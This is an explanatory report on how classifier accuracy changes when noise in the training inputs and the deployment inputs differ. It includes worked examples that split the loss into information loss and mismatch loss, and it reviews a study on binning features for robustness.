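# How neural networks lose accuracy when training noise and deployment noise differ

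## What are the four combinations of training and deployment noise?

A classifier takes a set of measurements, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a wearable sensor, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Noise in the measurements makes this harder. The noise can be in the examples the classifier learns from, in the inputs it later runs on, or in both. A hospital may train a neural network on carefully checked scans and then run it on noisier scans from an older machine. A factory may train one on years of data from a poor sensor and then install a better sensor. Since the training data and the deployment data can each be clean or noisy, there are four combinations, and the same kind of network can perform very differently from one to another.

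### What a classifier learns and what a test measures

A neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations with many adjustable weights. It is trained on labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label. A loss function measures how far the network's output for x is from y, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), explains that this average is a proxy for the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came. Training doesn't take any other population into account, so if the training inputs are grainy, the weights end up suited to grainy inputs.

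Developers measure how well training worked by holding back some labelled examples, the test set, and counting how many the network gets right. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describe this measure, test accuracy, as central to the field's progress, but note that it assumes inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the training examples. When they don't, the measured error no longer represents the error of interest, according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a 1990s thesis on language processing, adds that if training and test data come from the same distribution, and noise causes part of the error, both sets carry the same noise. An ordinary test score therefore measures accuracy when training and deployment noise match.

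Testing also differs from deployment. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that the correct labels are usually missing when a deployed model makes predictions, so nobody can count the errors. Researchers who study noise therefore imitate deployment by adding noise to a labelled test set.

### Noise in inputs and noise in labels

Quinlan, in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), uses a collection of patient histories to illustrate errors in inputs and labels. A false positive on a blood test is an error in the input, and a wrong diagnosis is an error in the label. The four combinations involve only input noise, with every label correct.

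Label noise and input noise do different damage. Quinlan tested decision trees, which classify by checking one attribute at a time, on 551 chess positions, each described by 39 yes-or-no attributes. He replaced values at random, built a tree from the result, then corrupted the positions afresh and classified them. The error rate was 5.5% with 10% noise in the labels and 18.9% with 10% noise in all the attributes. More label noise kept raising the error rate until the tree was guessing (49.6% at full noise), whereas the error rate from attribute noise peaked at about 30% and then fell slightly, because at high noise the algorithm ignored the attributes and always predicted the more common class. Theorists have studied input noise much less than label noise, according to *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues,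 2026).

### The common types of noise

For example, a row of five grey pixels might have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. This row shows a thin bright line on a dark background. In the formulas below, $x$ is a pixel's clean value and $\tilde{x}$ is its value after corruption.

| Type | Formula | One possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian noise | $\tilde{x} = x + n$, with $n$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here 0.1) | 0.15, −0.02, 0.98, 0.07, 0.20 |
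| Additive uniform noise | $\tilde{x} = x + u$, with $u$ equally likely to fall anywhere between $-a$ and $a$ (here $a$ = 0.1) | 0.19, 0.06, 0.83, 0.12, 0.00 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | $\tilde{x} = 0$ with probability $p/2$, $1$ with probability $p/2$, otherwise $x$ (here $p$ = 0.2) | 0.1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Pixel replacement | $\tilde{x} = (1-b)x + bu$, where $b$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and $u$ is random between 0 and 1 (here $p$ = 0.2) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.37, 0.1, 0.1 |
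| Blur | $\tilde{x}_i = \sum_k g_k x_{i-k}$, a weighted average of neighbouring pixels (here with weights ¼, ½, ¼) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, match three of these to faults in real equipment. Gaussian noise imitates ordinary sensor noise, salt-and-pepper noise imitates malfunctions and bit errors in transmission, and blur imitates poor focus or motion. The researchers count Gaussian noise as mild at a σ of 0.1 and strong at 0.5, and salt-and-pepper noise as mild at 5% of pixels and strong at 20%. Their blur is Gaussian, with weights that follow a bell curve whose width sets the strength. Unlike the other two, blur is not random, so the same image always gives the same blurred image. The broader term "corruption" covers both blur and the random kinds.

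Noise levels from different studies are hard to compare. Tahmassebpur and colleagues add noise using $\tilde{x} = (1-p)x + p\xi$, where $\xi$ is the random part, so the picture fades as the noise grows, and a p of 0.5 is a different condition from a σ of 0.5. When noise replaces values at random, a replacement can also equal the original, which leaves the true noise level below the nominal one. Quinlan describes an opposite case, in which a fault flips every value of a yes-or-no attribute. All the values are wrong, but no information is lost, so a tree that learned from flipped data would do as well as before. A tree that learned from correct data would make errors wherever it relied on that attribute, entirely because the training and deployment data differ.

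### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and signal-to-noise ratio

Accuracy is the number of correct classifications divided by the number of inputs. It can mislead when one class is rare. Mannino, Yang and Ryu (2007), in *Classification Algorithm Sensitivity to Training Data with Non Representative Attribute Noise*, used a set of company records in which the two classes, bankrupt and not bankrupt, split about 3 to 97. A classifier that answered "not bankrupt" every time would reach 97% accuracy without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy guards against this by averaging the share of each true class that the classifier gets right:

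$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative cases that the classifier labels correctly, FN is the number of positives it labels negative, and FP is the number of negatives it labels positive. The do-nothing classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy equals accuracy when the classes are the same size.

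Papers on speech usually give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the energy of the signal (the sum of its squared values) divided by the energy of the noise. In decibels, the ratio is $10 \log_{10}(\lVert s \rVert^2 / \lVert n \rVert^2)$, where s is the signal and n is the noise, so a higher figure means cleaner data. The signal has 100 times the energy of the noise at 20 decibels and 10 times at 10 decibels. The Gaussian example in the table has a ratio of about 14 decibels.

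### The table of four cells

Write A(train, test) for the accuracy of a network trained under the first condition and tested under the second. Ibias, Capała and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Noise Robustness through Abstractions and its Impact on Machine Learning*, ran all four cells and gave an everyday case for each:

| | Clean test inputs | Noisy test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean training inputs** | A(clean, clean): medical laboratory data that have passed repeated quality checks, in training and in use | A(clean, noisy): a curated training set, then field data that are noisier than expected |
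| **Noisy training inputs** | A(noisy, clean): training data from a sensor with large errors, then a better sensor in its place | A(noisy, noisy): the same noisy sensor throughout |

Training and deployment conditions match in the top left cell, and also in the bottom right cell if the noise is of the same type and level in both. They don't match in the other two cells. Ibias and colleagues also put adversarial attacks in the top right cell. In these attacks, someone chooses a small change to the input to cause an error.

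Two studies of the same combination can run quite different experiments, because "noisy" does not always mean the same thing. Ibias and colleagues add noise to every value in the data. In *Normalizing Flow based Hidden Markov Models for Classification of Speech Phones* (2021), "noisy training" means training on a mixture of clean recordings and recordings with white noise at 10 decibels. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues vary the share of noisy training images from none to all, separately from the strength of the noise.

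The table also depends on the noise being unrelated to the label. If every recording of one class came from a room with a humming fan, a model could identify that class by the hum. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) tested this situation and found much higher accuracy on the noisy test set than on the clean one at every noise level. The model might only have adapted to noisy sound, but the gap closed when the researchers also added the noise of every other class to each recording, so that the noise no longer indicated the label. This suggests that the model had been using the noise to identify the class. When the researchers had to estimate the noise from the recordings, the gap closed only partly in the noisier settings.

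### Two ways to read the table

In a hypothetical example, a network trained without noise scores 95% on clean inputs and 60% on noisy ones, while a network trained with noise scores 90% on clean inputs and 80% on noisy ones.

Each row shows how one network's accuracy changes with test noise. When the inputs become noisy, the clean-trained network loses 35 points and the noise-trained one loses 10. Someone who already has a network can use the rows to see how a worse or better sensor would affect it. Each column shows how training changes accuracy when the sensor stays the same. Noise training raises accuracy by 20 points on noisy inputs and lowers it by 5 on clean ones. Someone who has a sensor can use the columns to decide what data to train on. "Noise lowers accuracy" and "noise raises accuracy" are both true here, because the first describes test noise along the rows and the second describes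 training noise down the right-hand column.

Experiments show the same two patterns. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with different shares of the pixels replaced, then tested each network on digits with different shares replaced. For each level of test noise, the best training level was close to the test level, so clean training data were not the best choice for noisy tests. Each network was most accurate on clean test data, whatever noise level it was trained on.

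Mannino and colleagues made both comparisons, using low and high noise in place of clean and noisy. They studied decision trees, logistic regression and other methods outside neural networks, and scored them by how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. To judge the training data, they compared classifiers under the same test noise. To judge the value of cleaning field data, they compared the scores of one classifier, trained on noisy data, under low and high test noise. An organisation pays for changes to training data and field data separately, so it needs a separate estimate of the value of each. A third comparison, along the diagonal from A(clean, clean) to A(noisy, noisy), changes the training and test noise together. It helps separate the accuracy lost to the noise itself from the accuracy lost to the mismatch.

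### Noise mismatch as a distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of training inputs and deployment inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* sorts the cases by what stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), does not. In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes.

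A noise mismatch seems to be a form of covariate shift, because noise makes a photograph grainier without changing its correct label. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) classifies it that way and compares it with a change in the mix of classes. On a common test set, training data noise with a σ of 0.10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and a σ of 0.15 lowered it by about 21, with large differences between runs. Changing the class mix lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points. The two kinds of change have no common scale, so this comparison cannot rank them in general, but it does show how steeply the loss of accuracy can rise with noise.

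The rule that links an object to its label stays fixed when the noise changes, but the probability of each label given a particular reading can change. For example, if two equally common classes have true signals of +1 and −1, and a sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of the first class after a reading x is $1/(1 + e^{-2x/\sigma^2})$. A reading of 0.5 makes that class 98% likely if σ is 0.5, but only 73% likely if σ is 1. A network trained on the less noisy sensor would therefore be far too confident on the noisier one.

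The term "measurement shift", from *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021), comes closer. It describes a change in the system that measures an object to produce the network's input, while the object and its label stay the same, as when a hospital buys a different scanner. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues use the term only when restoring the features that the network used before is enough to restore its accuracy. It therefore suits a change of brightness better than heavy noise, which may have destroyed those features.

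Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which sensor readings come to average 2. If the sensor still responds to the outcome as it did before, the average outcome is now 2. If each reading still implies the same outcome as before, the average outcome is 1. The readings would be exactly the same in either case. An experimenter who adds noise to a test set knows that only the measurements have changed, but a traffic camera's images may get worse as its lens slowly wears while the traffic itself also changes.

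## Why does accuracy fall, and how much of the fall is due to the mismatch?

A network trained on clean inputs loses accuracy on noisy ones for two reasons. First, the noise hides some of the evidence about the correct label, which would lower any classifier's accuracy. Second, the network uses the remaining evidence poorly, because it learned from clean inputs how much weight to give each part of the input. A small example with exact answers lets us calculate each effect separately.

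### An example with two features

Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two measurements. Feature 1 is 0.5y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Feature 2 is y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. This noise is part of the clean data, since even a good sensor has some. Feature 1 has a smaller signal but much less noise, so its two class means are ten standard deviations apart, compared with two for feature 2.

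A linear rule computes a score, $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and outputs +1 if the score is positive. By Bayes' rule, the best weight for each feature is its mean when y is +1, divided by its variance. On clean data, the weights are 0.5/0.01 = 50 for feature 1 and 1/1 = 1 for feature 2.

When y is +1, the score follows a normal distribution with mean $0.5w_1 + w_2$ and variance $w_1^2v_1 + w_2^2v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the features. The answer is right whenever the score is above zero, and the case of y = −1 is a mirror image, so the accuracy is

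$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{0.5w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2v_1 + w_2^2v_2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now suppose that deployment adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features. Variances add, so $v_1$ rises from 0.01 to 1.01 and $v_2$ from 1 to 2. A classifier trained on inputs with this noise has weights of 0.5/1.01, or about 0.495, and 1/2 = 0.5. The formula then gives all four cells:

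| Cell | Weights | Variances at test | Mean of score ÷ its standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(clean, clean) | 50 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 | 26 / 5.10 = 5.10 | about 100% |
| A(clean, noisy) | 50 and 1 | 1.01 and 2 | 26 / 50.3 = 0.517 | 69.7% |
| A(noisy, noisy) | 0.495 and 0.5 | 1.01 and 2 | 0.748 / 0.865 = 0.865 | 80.6% |
| A(noisy, clean) | 0.495 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 1 | 0.748 / 0.502 = 1.488 | 93.2% |

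The deployment noise multiplies the variance of feature 1 by 101 but only doubles that of feature 2. The clean-trained rule still gives feature 1 fifty times the weight of feature 2. In a typical case with y = +1, the clean readings are 0.5 and 1. If noise lowers feature 1 by 0.6, the clean-trained score falls from 26 to −4, and the answer is wrong. The noise-trained score falls only from 0.75 to 0.45, so its answer is still right.

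Clean training produces a rule that depends on feature 1, which is precise but easily corrupted by noise, while noise training spreads the weight across both features. On noisy inputs, the clean-trained rule is less accurate than feature 2 alone, which gives 76.0%. On clean inputs, the noise-trained rule gives too little weight to feature 1, which is almost perfect there. This matters when a sensor upgrade makes the inputs cleaner.

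### Information loss and mismatch loss

The clean-trained rule is 30.3 points less accurate on noisy inputs than on clean ones. Of this drop, 19.4 points are information loss, A(clean, clean) minus A(noisy, noisy), which remains even after retraining on the noise. The other 10.9 points are mismatch loss, A(noisy, noisy) minus A(clean, noisy), which retraining removes.

The split is exact in this example because both matched rules are the best possible. The best accuracy any rule can reach, linear or not, is $\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.5^2/v_1 + 1^2/v_2}\right)$. This is a special case of a formula for two Gaussian classes in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

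The shares depend on how strong the noise is. The same calculation for other levels of deployment noise, with the noise-trained rule retrained at each level, gives:

| Standard deviation of added noise | A(clean, noisy) | A(noisy, noisy) | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 69.7% | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 10.9 points |
| 3 | 56.9% | 64.0% | 36.0 points | 7.1 points |

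Information loss keeps growing as the noise increases. Mismatch loss peaks at about 11 points, when the noise has a standard deviation slightly above 1, and then shrinks, because under very heavy noise even the best weights are little better than guessing.

Heavy training noise makes the two variances nearly equal, so the ratio of the noise-trained weights approaches the ratio of the means, 0.5 to 1. The rule then assigns each input to the class whose average it resembles more. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the same limit for very wide neural networks trained on heavily corrupted inputs. To a first approximation, such a network, whatever its depth, compares each input with the average clean training example of every class. In their experiments, networks began to depart noticeably from this rule when noise replaced less than about 90% of the pixels.

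### Why noise cannot help the best possible classifier

The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, gives each input its most probable label. Independent noise can't raise its accuracy. If a rule reaches 80.6% on noisy inputs, anyone with the clean inputs could add the same kind of noise, apply that rule and also reach 80.6%. The best rule for clean inputs must therefore do at least as well. The argument fails if the noise carries information about the label, as when every recording of one class has the same hum.

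Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms*, study medical tests with two classes and Gaussian instrument noise. They measure a test by its error rate on the class it classifies less accurately, and prove that the lowest achievable value of this rate never falls as the noise grows.

They also show that noise can make a suboptimal classifier more accurate. In their example, readings from one class are spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 0.6 and 1 to 1.4, while readings from the other lie between 10 and 11. A boundary at 1 misclassifies 40% of the lower class. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces that to about 36%, because it pushes some readings just above 1 back across the boundary and almost none the other way. Without noise, a boundary at 5 would make no errors. A gain in accuracy from noisy inputs is therefore evidence that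 the classifier was not optimal, provided that the noise is independent of the label and the gain is not due to chance.

Some changes to the inputs cause no information loss. Theisen and colleagues prove that the error of the best classifier stays the same after any invertible transformation, meaning one that can be undone exactly. Quinlan's flipped attributes are an example, so the whole drop in accuracy there is mismatch loss. Random noise is different because nobody can subtract it without knowing its values.

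Denoising can't recover lost information either, because a filter only rearranges or discards what is in the noisy input. It can still help a network trained on clean images by making noisy inputs look more like its training images. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, smoothed test images of birds before classifying them. Light smoothing raised accuracy when the Gaussian noise had a variance above 10 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), but lowered it on images without noise. A wider filter made accuracy significantly worse.

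### Where the split is only approximate

With real data, nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so researchers have to make roughly the same comparison using trained networks instead. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts, warns against measuring the effect of a shift by testing one model on both old and new data, since the new data may be harder. It recommends keeping the test data fixed and comparing the model with one trained under the test conditions. This report calls the difference between the two models' accuracies mismatch loss.

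That comparison needs many labelled examples from the test conditions, and none of the *WILDS* datasets had enough. Where possible, the researchers instead trained the second model on a mixture of data from the training and test conditions. When the task was to find wheat heads in photographs of North American fields, a model trained on European fields scored 49.6%, and one trained on the mixture scored 63.3%. The gap of 13.7 points may understate the loss due to the mismatch, because the second model had to fit both continents.

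In another case, the mismatch did not explain the differences in performance. Models were trained to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gaps. The researchers suggest that the data were noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing. If so, the data lacked information the models needed, and more data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

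Even when training and deployment noise match, a trained network can fall short of the best possible classifier. *Beyond the Loss Curve* tested five kinds of network on generated images for which the best possible accuracy was 99.77%. The networks reached 97.0% to 98.0%, and longer training closed the gap. Theisen and colleagues also generated datasets with a known optimum, and found that leading networks came very close to the optimum in some cases but not in others.

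A network's shortfall from an ideal observer can grow with the noise, and then it doesn't cancel out when one matched accuracy is subtracted from the other, as a constant shortfall would. *Homodyne versus heterodyne detection near Gaussian states* (2026) compares a network with an ideal observer at telling quantum states of light apart. Without noise, the network's error was 4.1% and the observer's was 0.03%. With 20% dephasing, a disturbance that blurs the phase of the light, the errors were 17.3% and 4.5%. The noise therefore raised the network's error by 13.2 points and the observer's by only about 4.5. Using the network's drop in accuracy to measure lost information would overstate the loss roughly threefold.

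Limited training data can also lower accuracy in a way that looks like information loss. Theisen and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of having too few examples from the difficulty of the data themselves. Noise makes the shortage of examples worse. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on digits with 97% of the pixels replaced, then measured how strongly the output for the correct class stood out from random variation between training sets. This signal-to-noise ratio grew almost in proportion to the number of training images. A network trained on a small noisy dataset may therefore score well below what the noisy inputs allow.

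Training can also fail. *WILDS* left out a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA, partly because training didn't produce a model that worked across all cell types, even with data from each. The researchers suspected that the model or its inputs were too limited. If training on noisy inputs fails in this way, A(noisy, noisy) can drop below A(clean, noisy), making the calculated mismatch loss negative. This can't happen with ideal classifiers, because the best rule for noisy inputs is at least as good on them as any other rule.

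### Do real networks rely on fragile features?

The two-feature example has a fragile feature by design. Evidence that real networks depend on such features comes largely from studies of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves form broad patches of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form fine detail and texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency. Fine detail is therefore much like feature 1, a weak signal that is easy to read in a clean image but easily swamped by noise.

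Networks can use this weak signal to classify images. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained and tested networks on what was left. The networks classified more than half of the images correctly using detail that people can barely see.

The researchers added one wave pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the errors to find out which frequencies ordinary networks depend on. Networks trained without noise were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise were far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. This change resembles the shift of weight from feature 1 to feature 2.

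Their ImageNet results also allow a rough split of the loss. A standard network scored 76.2% on clean images and 44.9% on images with Gaussian noise, while a network trained with noise scored 69.6% on the noisy images. Of the 31.3 points lost, about 6.6 are information loss and 24.7 are mismatch loss. The split is rough because the training and test noise did not match exactly. The training noise ranged from none to a standard deviation of 0.4, and the test score is an average over five noise levels. The mismatch still accounts for most of the drop, compared with about a third in the two-feature example. Much of the information in a photograph survives the noise, probably because its many thousands of pixels repeat a lot of it.

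Reliance on high frequencies explains only part of this mismatch loss. When Yin and colleagues built a filter into the network that removed high frequencies in both training and testing, accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.9% to 49.0%, far below the 69.6% from training with noise. Similarly, in the two-feature example, dropping feature 1 raises accuracy from 69.7% to 76.0%, but reweighting both features raises it to 80.6%, because a fragile feature still carries some information under noise.

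Later studies give mixed results on whether networks that rely less on fine detail cope better with noise. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), noise at the highest frequencies lowered accuracy by 29.6 points for a standard ImageNet model, but by only 12.2 points for a model that responded less to fine texture. Two other studies tested broader kinds of noise and found the opposite. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a penalty on large weights biased a network towards low frequencies. This network coped better with lost resolution than the standard network, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise, perhaps because it had lost redundant features that the standard network kept. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trains networks to respond in the same way to an image and its blurred copy. This helped substantially with pixelated images but lowered accuracy on noisy ones by 1.91%.

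*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined small image changes chosen to cause errors, rather than random noise. In standard networks, these changes had more of their energy at high frequencies, which suggests that the networks were most sensitive there. The researchers scrambled the higher frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images, so that only the low frequencies in those images remained informative. Networks trained this way relied much more on low frequencies, but resisted the error-causing changes only slightly better.

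Some of a network's sensitivity may come from parts of the input that were never useful. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) argues that nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to become insensitive to changes unrelated to the label. For example, the corner pixels in clean images of handwritten digits are always black, with a value of 0. The training update for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies, so the weights on the corner pixels keep their random starting values unless something else in the training shrinks them. They have no effect on clean images, but when a noisy sensor makes the corners flicker, they pass the noise on to the rest of the network. Noise in the training images makes the same weights raise the training loss, so it penalizes this sensitivity.

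## What did a study that ran all four combinations find?

A formula gives the accuracy in every cell of the two-feature example, but real data requires training the networks and counting their errors. Ibias and colleagues did this for five sets of numerical measurements. They wanted to know whether a network is more robust to noise when it receives coarse categories, such as "between 0.4 and 0.5", instead of exact values, such as 0.4372. Sorting values into these categories, or bins, erases small differences, many of which are noise. It also erases some information about the label, which could lower accuracy.

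### Data, network and noise

Three of the datasets are small. Ionosphere has 351 radar returns with 34 features each, Sonar has 208 echoes from mines and rocks with 60 features, and Wisconsin Breast Cancer has 569 cases with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The other two are much larger. Accelerometer has 102,000 readings with 4 features, and Higgs has 100,000 particle-physics records with 28. Every item belongs to one of two classes.

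The network has three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. Ibias and colleagues deliberately didn't tune it, because they thought that a very good network might score well on any version of the data. They trained it on three versions:

- **Raw values**, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Deciles**, which divide each feature into ten bins holding equal numbers of training values.
- **A single threshold**, which divides each feature into two bins at the point that best separates the classes, judged by balanced accuracy.

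They chose these two kinds of binning after comparing twelve schemes on the same datasets without added noise, which may have given binning a small advantage.

Gaussian noise affected every value, with a strength of up to 10% of the feature's range. The researchers repeated the experiment 10 times, with new noise but the same starting weights each time, and averaged the results.

If "strength" means the noise's standard deviation, setting it to 10% of a feature's range adds heavier noise in a large dataset than in a small one, because a large dataset contains more extreme values. For a feature that follows a bell curve, 208 values typically span about 5.5 standard deviations, and 100,000 values span about 8.8. The noise's standard deviation would then be 0.55 times the feature's with 208 values and 0.88 times with 100,000.

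### Why binning absorbs some noise and magnifies the rest

Suppose a feature has one cut at 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that noise pushes a value across the cut is Φ(−d/0.05), where d is the value's distance from the cut. A value of 0.60, which is two standard deviations away, changes bin about 2% of the time, while a value of 0.52 changes bin 34% of the time. If the value stays in its bin, the noise has no effect on the network's input, but if it changes bin, the input jumps from one end of its scale to the other, even if the noise moved the reading by only 0.03.

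More cuts make these changes more common but smaller. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 4% of them change bin with a single cut at 0.5. With nine evenly spaced cuts, about 35% change bin, nearly always to an adjacent one. The safest place for a cut is a gap in the data. If one class clusters at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, noise moves only about 3 values in 100,000 across a cut at 0.5. Where the classes overlap, many values lie close to even the best cut.

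The two-feature example shows how binning can fail. Cutting both features at zero, the best threshold for each, gives these accuracies when the added noise has a standard deviation of 1:

| Cell | Raw features | Binned features |
|---|---|---|
| A(clean, clean) | about 100% | about 100% |
| A(clean, noisy) | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| A(noisy, noisy) | 80.6% | 76.0% |
| A(noisy, clean) | 93.2% | 84.1% |

After binning, each feature only indicates a class, and the best rule follows the more reliable feature when the two disagree. A rule trained on clean data therefore still follows the fragile feature 1, which the noise often pushes across its cut. Binning also removes each reading's distance from the cut, which had shown how much to trust that reading.

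Like independent noise, binning cannot improve on the best rule for raw inputs, but it can help a network that has too few examples to find a good rule. This may have happened on Sonar, which has 60 features and only 208 entries. With no added noise, several kinds of binning gave higher accuracy there than raw values for all four types of classifier that Ibias and colleagues tried.

Noise in the training data also shifts the bin boundaries. Ibias and colleagues compared bins computed from clean and noisy data and found that noise changed the bin sizes by up to 40%. With the better binning method for each dataset, the change was at most 10%.

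Whether binning helps can depend on where the cuts are. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on noisy ones, changing only the positions of the cuts. This type of classifier turns each image into bits, one per cut per pixel, and looks up groups of bits in a memory. The noise randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

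| Position of the six cuts per pixel | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on noisy digits | Average number of bits changed, out of 4,704 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 94.2% | 94.3% | 52 |
| Based on the pixel's mean and spread in the training data | 95.2% | 10.1% | 613 |

An accuracy of 10.1% is no better than guessing among ten digits. Cuts based on the training data bunch together where a pixel's values are most common. For instance, if a pixel has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four cuts all lie between 0.75 and 0.85, so a change of 0.1 can cross all of them.

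The digits suited evenly spaced cuts unusually well. About 81% of the test pixels are exactly 0, and the lowest cut, at about 0.14, was too high for the noise to push those pixels past it. The collapse with the other cuts was probably worse than it would be in an ordinary network, because in this network one changed bit sends a memory lookup to a different address. Cuts at deciles carry a milder form of the same risk, since they are also close together where values are common.

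### Results in the four cells

Ibias and colleagues present their results in charts, without a table of accuracies, so the losses can't be split precisely into information loss and mismatch loss. For each combination that includes noise, they describe which version of the data had the smallest change from its own accuracy with clean training and clean testing.

When both the training and test data were clean, binned values sometimes scored higher than raw values, although the researchers had expected raw values to do slightly better. Binning also helped the network fit its training data more closely, but the loss on the test data sometimes rose, a sign of overfitting.

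With noisy training data and clean test data, binning did best. Results varied least with deciles on Ionosphere and Sonar, and with the single threshold on Accelerometer and Higgs. Raw and binned values tied on the remaining dataset.

**Clean training, noisy testing.** The single threshold again varied least on the two large datasets, deciles on Ionosphere, and raw values on Sonar and Breast Cancer. Ibias and colleagues also put adversarial attacks in this cell, but they tested only random noise and left attacks to future work. Attacks can have very different effects from random noise. In experiments by Coutinho and colleagues, changes chosen to cross the cuts often fooled a binned classifier that random noise hardly affected.

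When both training and testing were noisy, raw values varied least on Ionosphere and Sonar, and the single threshold varied least on the two large datasets. Deciles were not the least variable on any dataset.

The table shows which version varied least in each case. The two entries marked with an asterisk follow by elimination.

| Dataset | Noisy training, clean testing | Clean training, noisy testing | Noisy training, noisy testing |
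|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | Deciles | Deciles | Raw |
| Sonar | Deciles | Raw | Raw |
| Breast Cancer | Level* | Raw | Threshold* |
| Accelerometer | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Higgs | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |

The researchers also calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across all four cells. It was lowest for deciles on Ionosphere and Sonar, and for the single threshold on Accelerometer and Higgs. The Sonar result is surprising because raw values varied least there in two of the three noisy cells. The most likely explanation is that raw values did much worse than deciles in the third, where training was noisy and testing was clean. A single figure doesn't show this difference between cells, so someone whose sensor is about to get noisier would learn more from the cell with clean training and noisy testing, where raw values did better.

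### Does binning make the network more robust?

Ibias and colleagues conclude that binned data are more robust to noise than raw data, whether the noise is in training, testing or both. They add that no kind of binning suits every dataset.

The count of wins is weaker evidence for binning than it looks, because raw values were compared with two kinds of binning. If all three versions were equally robust, a binned version would come first by chance in about 10 of the 15 cases, and binned versions did win 10. On the three small datasets, raw and binned values won four cases each and tied in one, although chance would have favoured binning by two to one.

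The large datasets give better evidence, since the single threshold came first in all six cases. This is unlikely to be luck, even though cases from the same dataset are not independent. Ibias and colleagues tentatively suggest using a single threshold for large datasets and deciles for small ones, but two large datasets are too few to show that size is the reason. The noise in those datasets may also have been heavier relative to the spread of the data, and Accelerometer has only four features, so either of these could have affected the result.

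Low variation also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A network that falls from 70% to 65% varies half as much as one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate in both conditions. A network that always gives the same answer doesn't vary at all. The measure even penalizes a network whose accuracy rises. Ibias and colleagues report that binning barely reduced accuracy on clean data, so uniformly poor networks probably don't explain their results. But without the accuracies in each cell, nobody can tell how often the steadier network was also the more accurate one.

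Coutinho and colleagues added random noise to records of network traffic and tested two classifiers that detect intrusions. Accuracy fell by an average of 24 points for one and 14 points for the other, but the one with the smaller drop missed slightly more of the malicious traffic (36% compared with 32%). These averages combine many settings, but they show that the size of an accuracy drop can mislead when it is reported without the starting accuracy and the types of error.

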